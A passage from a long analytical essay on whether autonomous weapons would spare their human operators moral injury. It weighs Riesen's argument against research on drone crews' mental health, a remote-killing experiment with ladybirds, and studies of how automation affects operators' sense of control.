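Premise 3 singles out the decision to kill, but a drone crew may also watch the target for days, see the bodies afterwards, doubt the intelligence or come to think the war is wrong. If these experiences cause most of the psychological harm, a machine that takes over only the decision will not help much.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh offers some support for the premise in *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury* (2015). He starts from the puzzle that soldiers can feel suicidal guilt over killings that were justified or accidental. An army therefore can't prevent this guilt just by making sure that its soldiers kill only when they should, so MacIntosh considers taking the decision to kill away from soldiers altogether, which he calls "moral offloading".

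But MacIntosh also mentions some evidence to the contrary. Soldiers trained to kill by reflex may suffer more than those who deliberate, because they do all their moral thinking afterwards. He therefore treats it as conjecture that soldiers are spared guilt when superiors far from the battlefield decide whom they kill. If deliberation offers some protection, a supervisor with five seconds to veto an attack could be worse off than a pilot who had an hour to think about it.

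People can also feel guilty about a decision they didn't make. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes the immense guilt that Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot, felt about the bombing of Hiroshima, in which he had a fairly minor part. One case shows only that this can happen, and defenders of premise 3 can accept it, since they need only hold that making the decision adds to the harm. How much it adds has to be estimated from studies of drone crews.

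### Where the burden goes

The second half of Premise 4 is much harder to establish than the first. An autonomous weapon does relieve its operator of selecting each target, but whether it adds an equal harm depends on what the operator still does and who else becomes involved.

MacIntosh notes that people must still program the weapons and order them into battle. They don't face the fear and chaos of combat, but they may feel guilt, as well as the moral exhaustion that he thinks comes from repeatedly making hard decisions. A reader of Riesen's post similarly points out that some people who worked on the Manhattan Project later felt guilty, including some who had not known what they were building. Riesen answers that the risk of psychological harm probably falls the further a person is from an unjustified killing, and that commanders and contractors are in any case the right people to carry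 the burden.

Autonomous weapons may not give their operators much distance from an attack, however. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on human-machine teams, examines how people become "enmeshed" with their machines and argues that this creates new forms of moral exposure. A supervisor who has set a weapon's limits, watched it work and let an attack run is involved in the result in a way that a programmer is not.

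Riesen also argues that fewer pilots and soldiers means less psychological harm. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that a burden is worse when it is concentrated on fewer people. Suppose that one supervisor replaces ten pilots who carried out ten strikes each, and oversees the same 100 strikes. If each strike puts a burden of one unit on a pilot, and the harm to each person is again the square of their total burden, the ten pilots suffer 1,000 units of harm between them. With the same burden per strike, the supervisor would suffer 10,000. The supervisor suffers less than the pilots did only if each strike weighs less than about a third as much on the supervisor as on a pilot. The numbers are made up and real distress doesn't follow a neat formula, but Riesen's argument depends on the relief per strike being large enough to make up for the greater number of strikes per person.

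Autonomous weapons might well spare their operators some distress, since someone who never selects a target or presses a button could feel only a small fraction of what a pilot feels. Molendijk and colleagues accept that autonomy could lighten the burden of life-or-death decisions, but they expect other problems to persist and new ones to arise. The size of each effect is an empirical question, and a fair test would have to compare people who fire weapons with people who supervise autonomous ones.

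### Reasons that might outweigh the operators' wellbeing

Some of the objections under premise 5 have little to do with operators. Strawser and two colleagues argued in 2015 that machines will always lack moral judgement because it cannot be reduced to rules. Riesen replies that an autonomous weapon only carries out judgements that humans made in advance, and that whether it can do so reliably is a matter for testing. Others fear that safer wars will be easier to start. Riesen answers that this objection would count against every technology that protects soldiers, including the drones that Strawser defends. Strawser therefore can't use the objection against him, but Riesen's answer doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

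Another objection is that autonomous weapons would spare operators one harm but expose them to another. Cappuccio and colleagues, who see moral injury as a deterioration of character, call it a disgrace that just societies and institutions have a commitment to prevent. They grant that autonomous weapons could in principle reduce it. But when they consider whether armed forces must therefore replace soldiers with machines, they answer that doing so brings "problematic trade-offs for the cultivation of military virtue". The opposite risk they identify is moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge well because they no longer practise.

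Cappuccio and his colleagues' position is more even-handed than others' use of it may suggest. Renic and Schwarz list them among the defenders of autonomous weapons, quoting their claim that such weapons can relieve personnel of the burden of killing. But in their virtue-ethics analysis, character is a reason both for and against the weapons. Soldiers lose some virtue if guilt makes them bitter and withdrawn, but also if they never have to make difficult decisions. One therefore cannot reject the weapons simply by saying that character matters more than comfort.

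Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, explains how the second kind of loss might happen. Military virtues are habits that soldiers acquire through practice on the job. If a machine makes the difficult choices, soldiers get less practice, and over the years their military ethics lose most of their substance and remain mainly in name. Güneysu worries more about this slow decline than about any single breach of the law.

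Someone who supervises an autonomous weapon still has to judge when to stop an attack, but would lose the practice that helped with such decisions. This differs from the many skills that disappear without much concern, such as soldiers' ability to ride a horse. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, presents the question as important but questions whether deskilling is the right concept for it.

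### How systematic killing changes those who do it

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, think the damage to operators goes beyond lost practice. They argue that killing as part of a system erodes people's moral agency, meaning their capacity to make their own moral judgements and act on them. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken ordinary people's inhibitions against taking part in massacres.

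The first is authorisation. People accept violence more readily when a legitimate authority approves it, and they defer to that authority's judgement. Renic and Schwarz argue that users come to treat an autonomous weapon as an authority because it seems neutral and cleverer than they are, and they rarely understand how it reached its result. The second, routinisation, breaks the work into small procedural steps, which leaves fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. An operator who has seconds to handle each alert concentrates on handling it correctly. The third, dehumanisation, strips the victims of their standing as people. For Kelman, it also diminishes the perpetrators, who no longer act on their own values. Software that presents a person as a pattern with a confidence score encourages both effects.

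Their examples include the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. Wayne Smith, a US medic, said that this rewarded killing and wrecked the soldiers' values. They also quote Barack Obama's admission about the US drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". They mention Nazi Germany as well, but say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally comparable to genocide. Güneysu is less careful and likens killing by autonomous weapon to the Nazi bureaucracy's mass murders.

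These cases make the danger credible, but they do not show that supervisors would succumb to it. Humans did the killing in all of them, and many factors besides systematisation were involved, including racism and pressure from above. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge in their notes that dehumanisation in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, while many accounts of the strikes themselves stress intimacy and psychological strain. The people closest to the killing may therefore have kept a stronger sense of its moral meaning than those who set the policy.

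Riesen answers part of this by arguing that although spreading responsibility could make drone pilots careless, it will have no effect on how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true once the weapon is in the air. Before then, people choose where it may search for targets and what confidence level a match requires, and they can be careless about both.

Renic and Schwarz's objection is also in tension with the worry that supervisors will be full of guilt. If systematic killing numbs operators, they may suffer less, as premise 4 says, but they will also care less about whom their weapons kill. If it doesn't numb them, they keep their moral agency and may suffer as a result. Killing could numb some operators and not others.

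### A pill against guilt

A thought experiment helps to separate the good reasons for sparing operators from the bad ones. It involves a pill that prevents soldiers from feeling any guilt about killing. The pill has no side effects, does not worsen their aim, and wears off when they leave the army. Premises 1 and 2 seem to give the state a reason to issue it, but many people would be appalled if it did.

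Part of the reason is that guilt restrains people. A soldier who knows that no killing will trouble them has one less reason to hold fire when in doubt. This counts against the weapon only to the extent that it makes its operators careless, since guilt never restrained the machine. Another worry, which doesn't apply to autonomous weapons, is that the pill interferes with a soldier's mind, perhaps under orders.

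The deeper objection is that the pill leaves soldiers doing what they did before but stops them from responding to it. A soldier who massacred a family would feel as little as one who shot an armed attacker. An autonomous weapon could spare its operator in a different way. The state could spare a member of a firing squad either by giving them the pill or by excusing them from duty. Excusing them does not blind them to anything, because they have not killed anyone. If an autonomous weapon really takes over the killing from its operator, using it is like being excused from duty, and the objection to the pill does not apply.

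A supervisor, however, is only partly excused, because they set the limits, switch the weapon on and let each attack run. Their relief is legitimate if they feel less because they have done less. But if they have done nearly as much and feel less because a machine carries out the attack, the weapon is working like the pill, and the same reason counts against it, although that reason may not be decisive.

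Riesen could also reply that the pill would abolish guilt, whereas he hopes autonomous weapons will shift it, together with responsibility, to the commanders and companies where he thinks it belongs. This is a good answer if those commanders and the companies' employees do feel guilty, but an engineer at a defence contractor who never hears about the strike will not.

It also isn't obvious that a state should refuse every such drug. MacIntosh argues that emotion-numbing drugs could help under some conditions, particularly against suicide, although they can't deal with moral injury completely because it is more than a felt emotion. A milder pill that took away only crushing or misplaced guilt, and left a person able to regret a real mistake, would be much easier to defend, and so would a weapon that had the same effect on its operators.

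### Two premises that need evidence

Philosophers can argue about premises 1, 2 and 5 without knowing much about any particular operator, although the objection from character also depends on facts. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what happens to people, and Riesen twice calls the effect on military personnel an empirical matter.

If premise 3 is right, crew members who decide on a strike or carry it out should fare worse afterwards than colleagues who watched the same strike on the same screens. If premise 4 is right, supervisors should fare better than drone crews who deal with similar targets, and the difference should remain when researchers include the commanders and programmers.

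## What killing from a distance does to drone crews

The crews of armed drones have been firing missiles from other continents since 2001, so their experience is a test of whether distance from killing protects people. Researchers have surveyed these crews, interviewed them and read their diaries. The results seem to conflict, partly because "distance" can mean several things that no longer occur together.

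### Physical, perceptual and moral distance

Physical distance is how far the crew is from the target. Perceptual distance is how little the crew can see and hear of the people they attack. Moral distance is how much the killing feels like somebody else's act, or like something other than killing.

*The Distance Paradox*, Lee's article based on research with British drone squadrons, shows that physical and perceptual distance grew together for most of the history of air warfare. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards and watched it crash from nearly 3,000 metres above. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew at up to 25,000 feet and saw burning cities but not the individual people in them. By 2003 the Royal Air Force had a cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. The Reaper drone then broke this pattern. Its crew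 may sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire, but at full zoom their view is not very different from McCudden's at 100 yards.

The camera's resolution is one reason for this closeness. Sixta Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, draws on interviews at US air bases and reports that crews can zoom in to within roughly ten feet of the place they have hit. The other reason is that crews can follow one person for weeks, because a Reaper can stay in the air for over 20 hours and crews relieve one another. A British pilot told Lee that a crew would know exactly when a target ate and when he drove to the mosque, and would see him playing with his children. After the strike, the aircraft stayed overhead longer than a jet usually can, and the crew watched his wife and children as others brought them the body.

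Moral distance depends less on the equipment, and language can increase it. McCudden wrote of shooting down "the Hun", British bombers had wartime directives to attack the "morale" of civilians, and some drone crews call a person who runs from an explosion a "squirter". Critics of drones expected screens to have the same effect and warned of a "PlayStation mentality", in which crews would kill as casually as if they were playing a video game.

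Critics who say that distance makes drone killing easier draw on Dave Grossman, who argues in *On Killing* that people find it easier to kill the further they are from the victim. Jai Galliott, a scholar of military robots, extended Grossman's scale by adding "drone range" at the far end, where killing should be easiest. Enemark replies that distance makes killing easier only if it also dulls perception, and that the drone's camera prevents this. Brandon Bryant, a former US sensor operator (the crew member who controls the camera and guides the missile), described his first strike, in 2007. He watched on an infrared image as a man bled from a severed leg until the body had cooled to the colour of the ground.

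Lee's observations also count against the comparison with video games. In July 2016 he sat behind a British sensor operator who held his breath for the half-minute of a missile's flight, then exclaimed that his heart was "beating out of [his] chest". His reaction shows that he wasn't indifferent, though a racing heart could come from excitement or fear of missing as much as from the moral weight of the act.

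### The diaries of US drone personnel

*Waging War from Remote Cubicles* (Rauch and Ansari, 2022) is the most detailed study of how this work feels. Rauch and Ansari obtained the private diaries of 43 people who worked or had worked in the US Air Force's drone programme: 24 operators, 12 pilots, five technicians and two support staff. The diarists had written for themselves, over periods of six months to 12 years, and the Air Force had no access to the diaries. Rauch and Ansari also interviewed all 43 for 45 minutes to two hours each, spent about 280 hours observing life and training around a US base, and read 2,937 documents. They sorted the material into themes as they collected it, then discussed their findings with some of the diarists.

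Diaries are a good source on people whose employer expects them to hide their feelings. But the researchers found their participants through referrals from one diarist to another, and people who keep a diary may brood more than their colleagues. The study also had no comparison group of fighter pilots or infantry. It can therefore show what troubles drone personnel, but not how common these troubles are or whether other soldiers suffer more.

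Rauch and Ansari call the crews' relationship with the people on their screens "distanciated intimacy". One diarist watched a family for so long that he wrote about its celebrations as if he had been a guest: "I attended the wedding of their second youngest son". He also watched the funerals of an aunt and several cousins after one of his unit's strikes. On dull night shifts, another crew flew over a rural district to catch up on the love life of a woman they had nicknamed Kim Kardashian. Another diarist thought the people below could have been living in the rural Midwest if they had worn different clothes.

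This familiarity has limits. The crews can't hear or smell what they are watching, and thick cloud can blur the picture enough to cause deadly mistakes. They can also know a man's habits without knowing who he is. One diarist asked how he could tell whether a truck's covered load was a bomb or the harvest, when the driver dressed like everybody else. Long surveillance had made the man seem more human to him but had not helped him tell whether the man was an enemy.

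The daily commute was another source of strain. Crews worked shifts of at least eight hours for six days in a row, then had three days off. An operator could be gathering intelligence in Pakistan and minutes later be on the way to his daughter's birthday party. One complained that "one has no such switch button in the head". Earlier wars had ended with a flight home and a long rest, but the drone crews could see no end to this one. One crew member felt like a "factory war worker instead of a soldier".

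Enemark suggests that going home every evening might make the killing harder for drone operators to live with, because it constantly reminds them of the ordinary rule against it. Soldiers on deployment live for months in a separate world where killing is part of the job, among comrades who do the same, while drone operators return each day to a world where killing is a terrible crime.

Some crew members liked being at home. One was glad that he no longer missed his children's school recitals, and another hoped to save his second marriage after long absences had ruined his first. Both later left the Air Force. These are only two cases, but they suggest that people can value being at home and still find the work unbearable.

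The personnel were also uneasy about killing people who could not hit back. "We sneak up on them and, boom, party is over," said one, who took his guilt and embarrassment home. An operator asked in her diary whether she could kill the same person face to face, and whether she was all right with taking a life "in cold blood". She stayed in the programme, and at the end of each shift she touched a bobblehead of Brian, a soldier who had died on a joint mission, to remind herself why she did the job.

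Mixed feelings were typical. Many participants were proud of protecting troops on the ground and relieved that there would be "no more funerals to go to", but they could also feel ashamed of their own safety. One was given a medal and a free haircut when he came back from Iraq. He killed more people in the drone programme than on that whole tour, but nobody cared.

Rauch and Ansari found that at first 21 of the 43 people coped by falling back on loyalty and the chain of command, 15 by looking for a new purpose, such as helping girls go to school, and seven by telling themselves that it was just a job. By the end of the study 14 had left, eight of the 36 with earlier military experience and six of the seven newcomers. The newcomer who stayed repaired the aircraft and had nothing to do with surveillance or strikes. One of the newcomers who left had been spending half his salary on alcohol,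 sleeping aids and Xanax.

These departures are an uncertain measure of moral harm. Newcomers also had less loyalty to the Air Force and less of a career to lose, and the study does not compare their departures with those from other units.

The two researchers also report that they saw no one deny responsibility in order to feel better. This is hard to accept given their own quotations. One pilot said that others were responsible for choosing targets and that he only carried out their decisions. Moral distance evidently varies a good deal between people who look at the same kind of screen.

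### Danger and permission to kill

Enemark explains the crews' discomfort with their own safety by looking at how soldiers justify killing. People regard killing as wrong in peacetime, so soldiers need some reason to think that war is different. Part of the traditional reason is that they might die too. In his words, "a preparedness to die is given in exchange for a license to kill". Even a sniper may have an accident behind enemy lines, and a jet may crash, but a drone crew in a ground station faces no such danger. The killing may then feel to the crew more like slaughter than war, even if lawyers have approved it and no civilian dies.

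His main example is a strike that Bryant took part in. The crew followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until the men were asleep, and killed them. Bryant later called this "cowardly murder".

Enemark describes how killing feels but does not claim to have measured how often crews feel this way. Accepting the risk of being killed would be a dubious moral justification for killing, since a hired killer gains no right to kill just because a bodyguard might shoot first. But people can be distressed that they lack this justification, even though philosophers would reject it.

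A more serious difficulty is that danger to the killer and danger from the victim usually go together, and Enemark's examples suggest that the second matters more. He cites Frank Crozier, a sniper who was in some danger himself but still felt guilty about killing a man who "was not menacing" him at that moment. In Lee's account, McCudden likewise flew in constant danger but hated to shoot down a pilot who had not seen him.

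Enemark's own distinction between two kinds of drone strike supports this reading. In close air support, the crew attacks fighters who are threatening friendly troops. In a targeted killing, it attacks someone far from any battle, often after long observation. Enemark expects targeted killing to carry the greater risk of moral injury, and crews do say they love protecting people on the ground. The crew is equally safe in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the target is about to hurt somebody and how well the crew has come to know him.

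Being safe probably still has some effect on crews in its own right, because soldiers take pride in courage. Rauch and Ansari's participants complained of having no "skin in the game" and of working for the "Chair Force". These complaints seem to express partly shame at not being a proper soldier, which crew members could feel even if they had no doubt that the killing was permissible.

Studying Ukraine's drone pilots could help to separate these influences. Many of them see their targets through a camera, as Reaper crews do, but work close enough to the front for Russian forces to hunt them. If being in danger makes killing feel more permissible, they should feel less guilt over similar strikes than crews in Nevada do, although the danger would also put them at greater risk of PTSD. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review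 by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cites a rate of 21.5 per cent for complex PTSD, a more pervasive form of the disorder, among Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat. That figure cannot settle the matter because it does not separate drone pilots from other troops.

### How many crew members fall ill

Most drone crew members do not develop a mental illness. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014), 4.3 per cent reported a pattern of moderate to extreme PTSD symptoms. The usual range for troops returning from deployment is 10 to 18 per cent. A companion paper by Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, also found lower rates than among soldiers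 back from Iraq and Afghanistan or in a 2010 survey of drone operators.

The operators' medical records showed a rate of only about 1 per cent. A survey counts everyone who has symptoms at the time, while records count new diagnoses. But some of the gap may come from people not reporting their symptoms, because a pilot who does so risks being taken off flying duty.

*Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) found that, after statistical adjustment, enlisted drone operators had a 34 per cent lower rate of PTSD diagnosis than other service members (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 46 per cent lower). However, the operators were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for PTSD. Among those who completed the screening questionnaire, operators scored only 1.26 points lower than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.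 Doctors may therefore have found fewer cases among operators partly because they screened them less often. Nelson and colleagues conclude that operators are not at increased risk, which fits these results better than the stronger claim that the job protects them.

Other studies found similar results. Enemark cites a study of US military records from 2003 to 2011 in which drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level that suggests a diagnosis, but the group was small, and a few of them could still have been seriously ill despite the low average.

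A crew member's job may affect their mental health. In US Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots had fewer mental health problems than airmen in other occupations. The rest of the drone crew had about the average rate overall, but a higher rate of PTSD. Sixta Rinehart's interviews suggest this may be because sensor operators look at the target most closely and guide the missile onto it, and because some join the military at 17.

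Between 2016 and 2018, Lee interviewed 45 serving members of Britain's Reaper force, 21 former members and 24 spouses or partners. He did not measure the rate of PTSD, but he heard of a small number of cases, and his impression was that the rate did not differ much from the 6.9 per cent that researchers had found among British personnel on the ground in Afghanistan.

Lee found that a few crew members were ill and a few seemed untouched, but a large group were affected and could bear it. Rory, a sensor operator, said that any colleague who denied being affected was lying. He also enjoyed the job and would not have changed anything about his five years in it. Ken missed the thrill of a successful attack. Jake hated having killed people, and hated that he now seemed able to live with it. These three men might have had similar scores on a symptom questionnaire, despite feeling differently about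 their work.

The most common complaint was exhaustion. Partners described crew members as tired all the time, and most thought that a crew member needed a long break after two and a half to three years. Xue and colleagues report that rotating shifts, weeks of more than 50 hours and more than two years in the job were more closely associated with distress than exposure to combat was. If these working conditions cause much of the distress, an air force could relieve a good part of it by hiring more people, without changing who or what selects the targets.

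Xue and colleagues present a worse picture than the figures support. They write that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and in some cases more common, but the main study they describe found a lower rate. They did not pool results from different studies to produce their own estimate. They also suggest that some operators escape diagnosis because the definition of PTSD requires direct exposure to danger. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the American diagnostic manual excludes distressing scenes that people see on a screen unless they see them as part of their work.

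A better reason for caution is that all these surveys measured PTSD, depression, anxiety or general distress, none of which is the same as moral injury. When an interviewer asked Bryant whether he had PTSD, he said his problem was "more moral injury". Sixta Rinehart mentions an estimate that 5 to 25 per cent of soldiers in general suffer moral injury, but she makes no claim about how common it is in drone crews.

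### An experiment with ladybirds

Because drone crews differ from other soldiers in so many ways, an experiment is the cleanest way to find out whether distance itself changes how killing feels. Such an experiment can't ethically use human victims, so in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) led participants to believe they were killing insects.

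The researchers told American undergraduates that they would be testing a prototype machine for crushing ladybirds, which could be useful for making dye or extracting DNA. A conveyor belt held ten ladybirds. The students had to kill at least two and could continue for as long as they liked. In fact, the switch only operated a noisemaker and no insects died. The researchers randomly assigned 107 students to sit two feet from the machine and 108 to operate it from another room, where they saw and heard it over a video link. They excluded ten students who had seen through the trick, leaving 205.

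Afterwards the students rated how troubled and upset they were and how much they had enjoyed the task. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, those beside the machine averaged 5.91 and those in the other room 5.06. The averages differed by 0.42 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.70), which is a modest effect. A randomly chosen student from beside the machine would have felt worse than a randomly chosen student from the other room about 62 times in 100.

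The remote students also killed slightly more ladybirds, 4.96 beyond the required two compared with 4.37, but this difference could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment with the same machine, remote participants killed significantly more insects but did not feel significantly better about it. The results of both experiments were in the expected direction, but each clearly supports only one of the two expected effects.

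Katz and colleagues also tried to find out why remoteness helped. The remote students did not find the task significantly less vivid or less real, and they did not think more about its benefits, but they did feel further away from the machine and the insects. Each extra point of felt distance went with about a quarter of a point less negative emotion. Felt distance may therefore help explain the effect, but the researchers measured both after the task, so students may instead have felt further away because they were less upset.

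The paper warns against applying the result too directly to war. Its participants had an average age of 19, lived in the United States and were mostly women. They killed insects in a laboratory for a few minutes. A student who disliked the task could stop after two ladybirds, whereas a drone crew carries out the strikes it is ordered to make. A crew may also have spent three weeks watching a person with their children before the strike, which the experiment did not reproduce.

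### Whether the findings conflict

The experiment and the diaries are compatible. Katz and colleagues found that people felt less bad when they were further away, but even the remote students felt bad enough to score slightly above the middle of the scale. A drone operator could be less upset by a strike than a soldier who killed the same man at close range, and still be upset enough to leave the Air Force. Rauch and Ansari had no soldiers at close range to compare with, so they could not have detected any protective effect of distance.

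Remoteness also meant something different in the two studies. In the laboratory, the remote students saw the same events as the others, but through a video link. A Reaper crew is much further away, but often sees far more of its target, and for much longer, than a soldier on the ground would. If feeling distant is what dulls the emotion, weeks of surveillance should weaken the protection. Katz and colleagues also suggest this, noting that a remote operator may come to see an enemy differently after learning about his routines and family.

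The students also rated their feelings only once, just after the task, whereas some of the British crew members talked about single strikes that had stayed with them for years. One, Jamie, was an intelligence coordinator who had joined the Reaper force to protect troops. In his first strike, the crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives, and several civilians died. "You never want to forget," he told Lee. A small reduction in distress on the day of a strike would be weak evidence of how someone like Jamie fares later.

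The surveys are the hardest to connect with either kind of research. When they show less PTSD in drone crews than in troops returning from a war zone, one obvious explanation is that nobody was shooting at the crews. The lower rate may have nothing to do with how the crews feel about killing. It also gives little support to the case for autonomous weapons, since a crew that flies a drone by remote control is already out of danger.

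Comparisons between people who fire and people who only watch bear more directly on the decision to kill, but are still preliminary. Xue and colleagues report that crews on strike missions feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, though perhaps have no more PTSD. They give no figures. Watching can be hard in itself. Lee cites a US Air Force surgeon's report that nearly one in five imagery analysts had witnessed a rape on screen within the past year.

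The Pentagon has been ordered to study the mental health of military drone crews, according to Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The study should cover PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury in both drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). If it reports the two groups separately and records which strikes each person saw, it could better show how much worse it is to fire a missile than to watch it land.

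## Powerlessness and control

Powerlessness is the experience of being unable to affect an outcome that matters morally, and soldiers with moral injuries often describe it. Defenders of supervised autonomous weapons respond that the supervisor can always abort, but a rule that allows this guarantees control in only one of at least four senses of the word.

### Four meanings of control

Authority on paper is what rules and orders entitle a person to do. Actual power is the ability to change the outcome. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Locus of control is a more general belief about whether events are controlled by oneself (internal) or by outside forces such as luck and powerful people (external).

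Authority, power, a feeling of control and a general belief that one shapes one's own life can each exist without the other three. Suppose a supervisor's orders entitle her to abort any attack, but jamming has cut her link to the drones and she knows they will carry on without it. She feels no control and has always thought that life is mostly luck, so she has only authority. Now suppose that the drones turn back if they lose their link, and a cleaner in the control room is about to unplug the transmitter. He has the power to stop the attack but no authority to do so. He doesn't know the drones exist, so he doesn't feel in control of them, and he doesn't much believe that he shapes his own life.

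A trainee watches a copy of the supervisor's screen at a console that isn't connected to anything. He presses "abort" just as a drone breaks off for unrelated reasons, and for a moment he feels that he stopped it, although he is usually a fatalist. A sergeant who firmly believes that people make their own luck is asleep at home during the attack. She has an internal locus of control, but no authority or power over these drones and no feeling of directing them.

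Authority is the easiest of the four to provide, because an army can create it by writing a rule. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines teams of human operators and drone swarms, mainly in disaster response, and warns that operators may keep their formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt the system, dissent from it or interpret a situation differently. Procedures meant to secure human control can become prompts on a dashboard that an operator has to confirm. These prompts give an inquiry good evidence that a human was in charge, but they may not give the operator any more power.

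### Why feeling powerless is a risk

The psychologist Julian Rotter published the best-known questionnaire on locus of control in 1966. Respondents choose between pairs of statements, such as that misfortunes result from people's mistakes or that they are partly due to bad luck. Psychologists often regard an internal locus as protective and an external one as a risk factor for mental ill health. They argue that someone who expects their actions to make no difference has little reason to look for a way out of trouble. Problems they could have solved then persist, which seems to confirm that trying is useless.

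A 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier supports part of this reasoning. They gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one group could stop them by pressing a panel. Later, all the dogs could escape new shocks by jumping over a barrier, but most of those that had lacked control failed to do so.

The evidence on people is less clear. Studies have repeatedly found that people with a more external locus of control tend to be more depressed, but depression can also make people feel that nothing they do matters. The questionnaires also measure a general belief about life, whereas an operator may feel powerless about one terrible night and capable otherwise.

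In their abstract for the Asser Institute, Molendijk and colleagues write that people normally assume they live in a coherent world where actions and outcomes are linked, and that an event that breaks this link can damage the assumption. They note that soldiers who experienced trauma on deployment frequently report a sense of powerlessness. In *The person underneath the uniform*, Brouwers studied the stories of 25 active or retired Dutch service members and found that feelings of powerlessness, anger and disappointment often came up. These feelings stemmed from strained relationships as well as violence. Neither source shows how often powerlessness leads to lasting harm, since soldiers who felt powerless and recovered quickly may have had less reason to talk about it.

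An internal locus of control helps when a person can affect what happens. When they can't, it may leave them with only one explanation, that they failed. Believing in outside forces might have been easier for Stephan, the Dutch veteran of Srebrenica, and also more accurate. Armies would therefore be mistaken to select or train operators to believe that everything depends on them.

Molendijk and colleagues note that soldiers in complex situations also report seeking external support. This could look like an external locus of control, because the soldier is relying on somebody else, but asking for help is also a way of gaining control. A supervisor who sees something odd on the screen and calls a legal adviser has more power over the outcome than one who tries to work it out alone. In the 1970s, the psychologist Hanna Levenson addressed part of this problem by measuring belief in powerful other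 people separately from belief in chance, but her scales do not distinguish a commander who dominates the operator from one who helps when asked.

Support matters after an attack as well. In *Moral Injury in Context*, Molendijk criticises armed forces that respond to moral injury with more mindfulness training and little else. This puts all the responsibility on the individual, which Molendijk thinks increases the risk. Blaming individual leaders is not enough either, because they too face impossible demands. Molendijk would rather see the organisation admit that its members face moral challenges and invest in ethical leadership and social support. For example, a commander might say openly that the abort button was useless in last night's attack, instead of offering the operator a course on resilience.

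### Measuring the sense of agency

People's reports of how much control they felt are unreliable, because they may want to take credit or avoid blame. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people make a voluntary movement, such as pressing a key, and then hear a tone, they tend to perceive the gap between the two as shorter than when the movement is involuntary. Researchers ask participants to estimate the gap in milliseconds and treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

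Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* to study how automation affects the person in charge. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them experts in flying, supervised an aircraft in a simulator. Whenever another aircraft appeared on their path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear.

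The researchers automated these steps one at a time. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it. At the third, the computer also entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest, the participant just watched. Each participant did nine trials at every level, with the levels in random order.

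The more the computer did, the longer the participants judged the gap to be, and the lower they rated their feeling of having caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3. Longer estimates were closely associated with lower ratings (the average correlation within a person was −0.84), but the effect on time estimates disappeared at the shortest of the three delays, 750 milliseconds.

The results below full automation are the most relevant to weapons. At the three lower levels of automation, participants had to press the same button to start the manoeuvre, but their sense of agency still fell as they lost the tasks of choosing and entering the heading. Requiring a person to press the button may therefore preserve less of the feeling of control than one would expect. The drone supervisor, who need not press anything once the weapon is searching, is closest to the participants who only watched.

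The experiment was small, and its participants were avoiding imaginary collisions rather than killing anyone. Researchers also dispute what intentional binding means. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* concludes that people may show the effect simply because their action lets them control when something happens, not because the brain predicts the action's results. The article leaves open how far this weakens the link with agency. The participants' own ratings partly support Berberian and his colleagues' interpretation, but those ratings could simply reflect knowing what the computer had done.

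Other research suggests that supervisors might keep more of their sense of agency than this experiment implies. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people who controlled whether a goal was reached felt agency regardless of how well they controlled the detailed movements. A supervisor who thinks hard about the area, the time limits and the target profile might therefore feel in charge of drones they never steer. In the French experiment, by contrast, the computer took over the choice of heading first. The supervisor loses this advantage if someone else built the profile and the supervisor only confirms it.

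The review also distinguishes the feeling of agency, which is immediate and unreflective, from the judgement of agency, which people make when they consider whether they caused something. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others. The cadets made these decisions without AI support, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their choices in morally difficult cases. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in these cases than in others, but they said they felt less responsible when working with either AI. An operator may therefore feel closely involved in an attack and still judge, when asked, that the machine partly caused it.

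### Acting under orders

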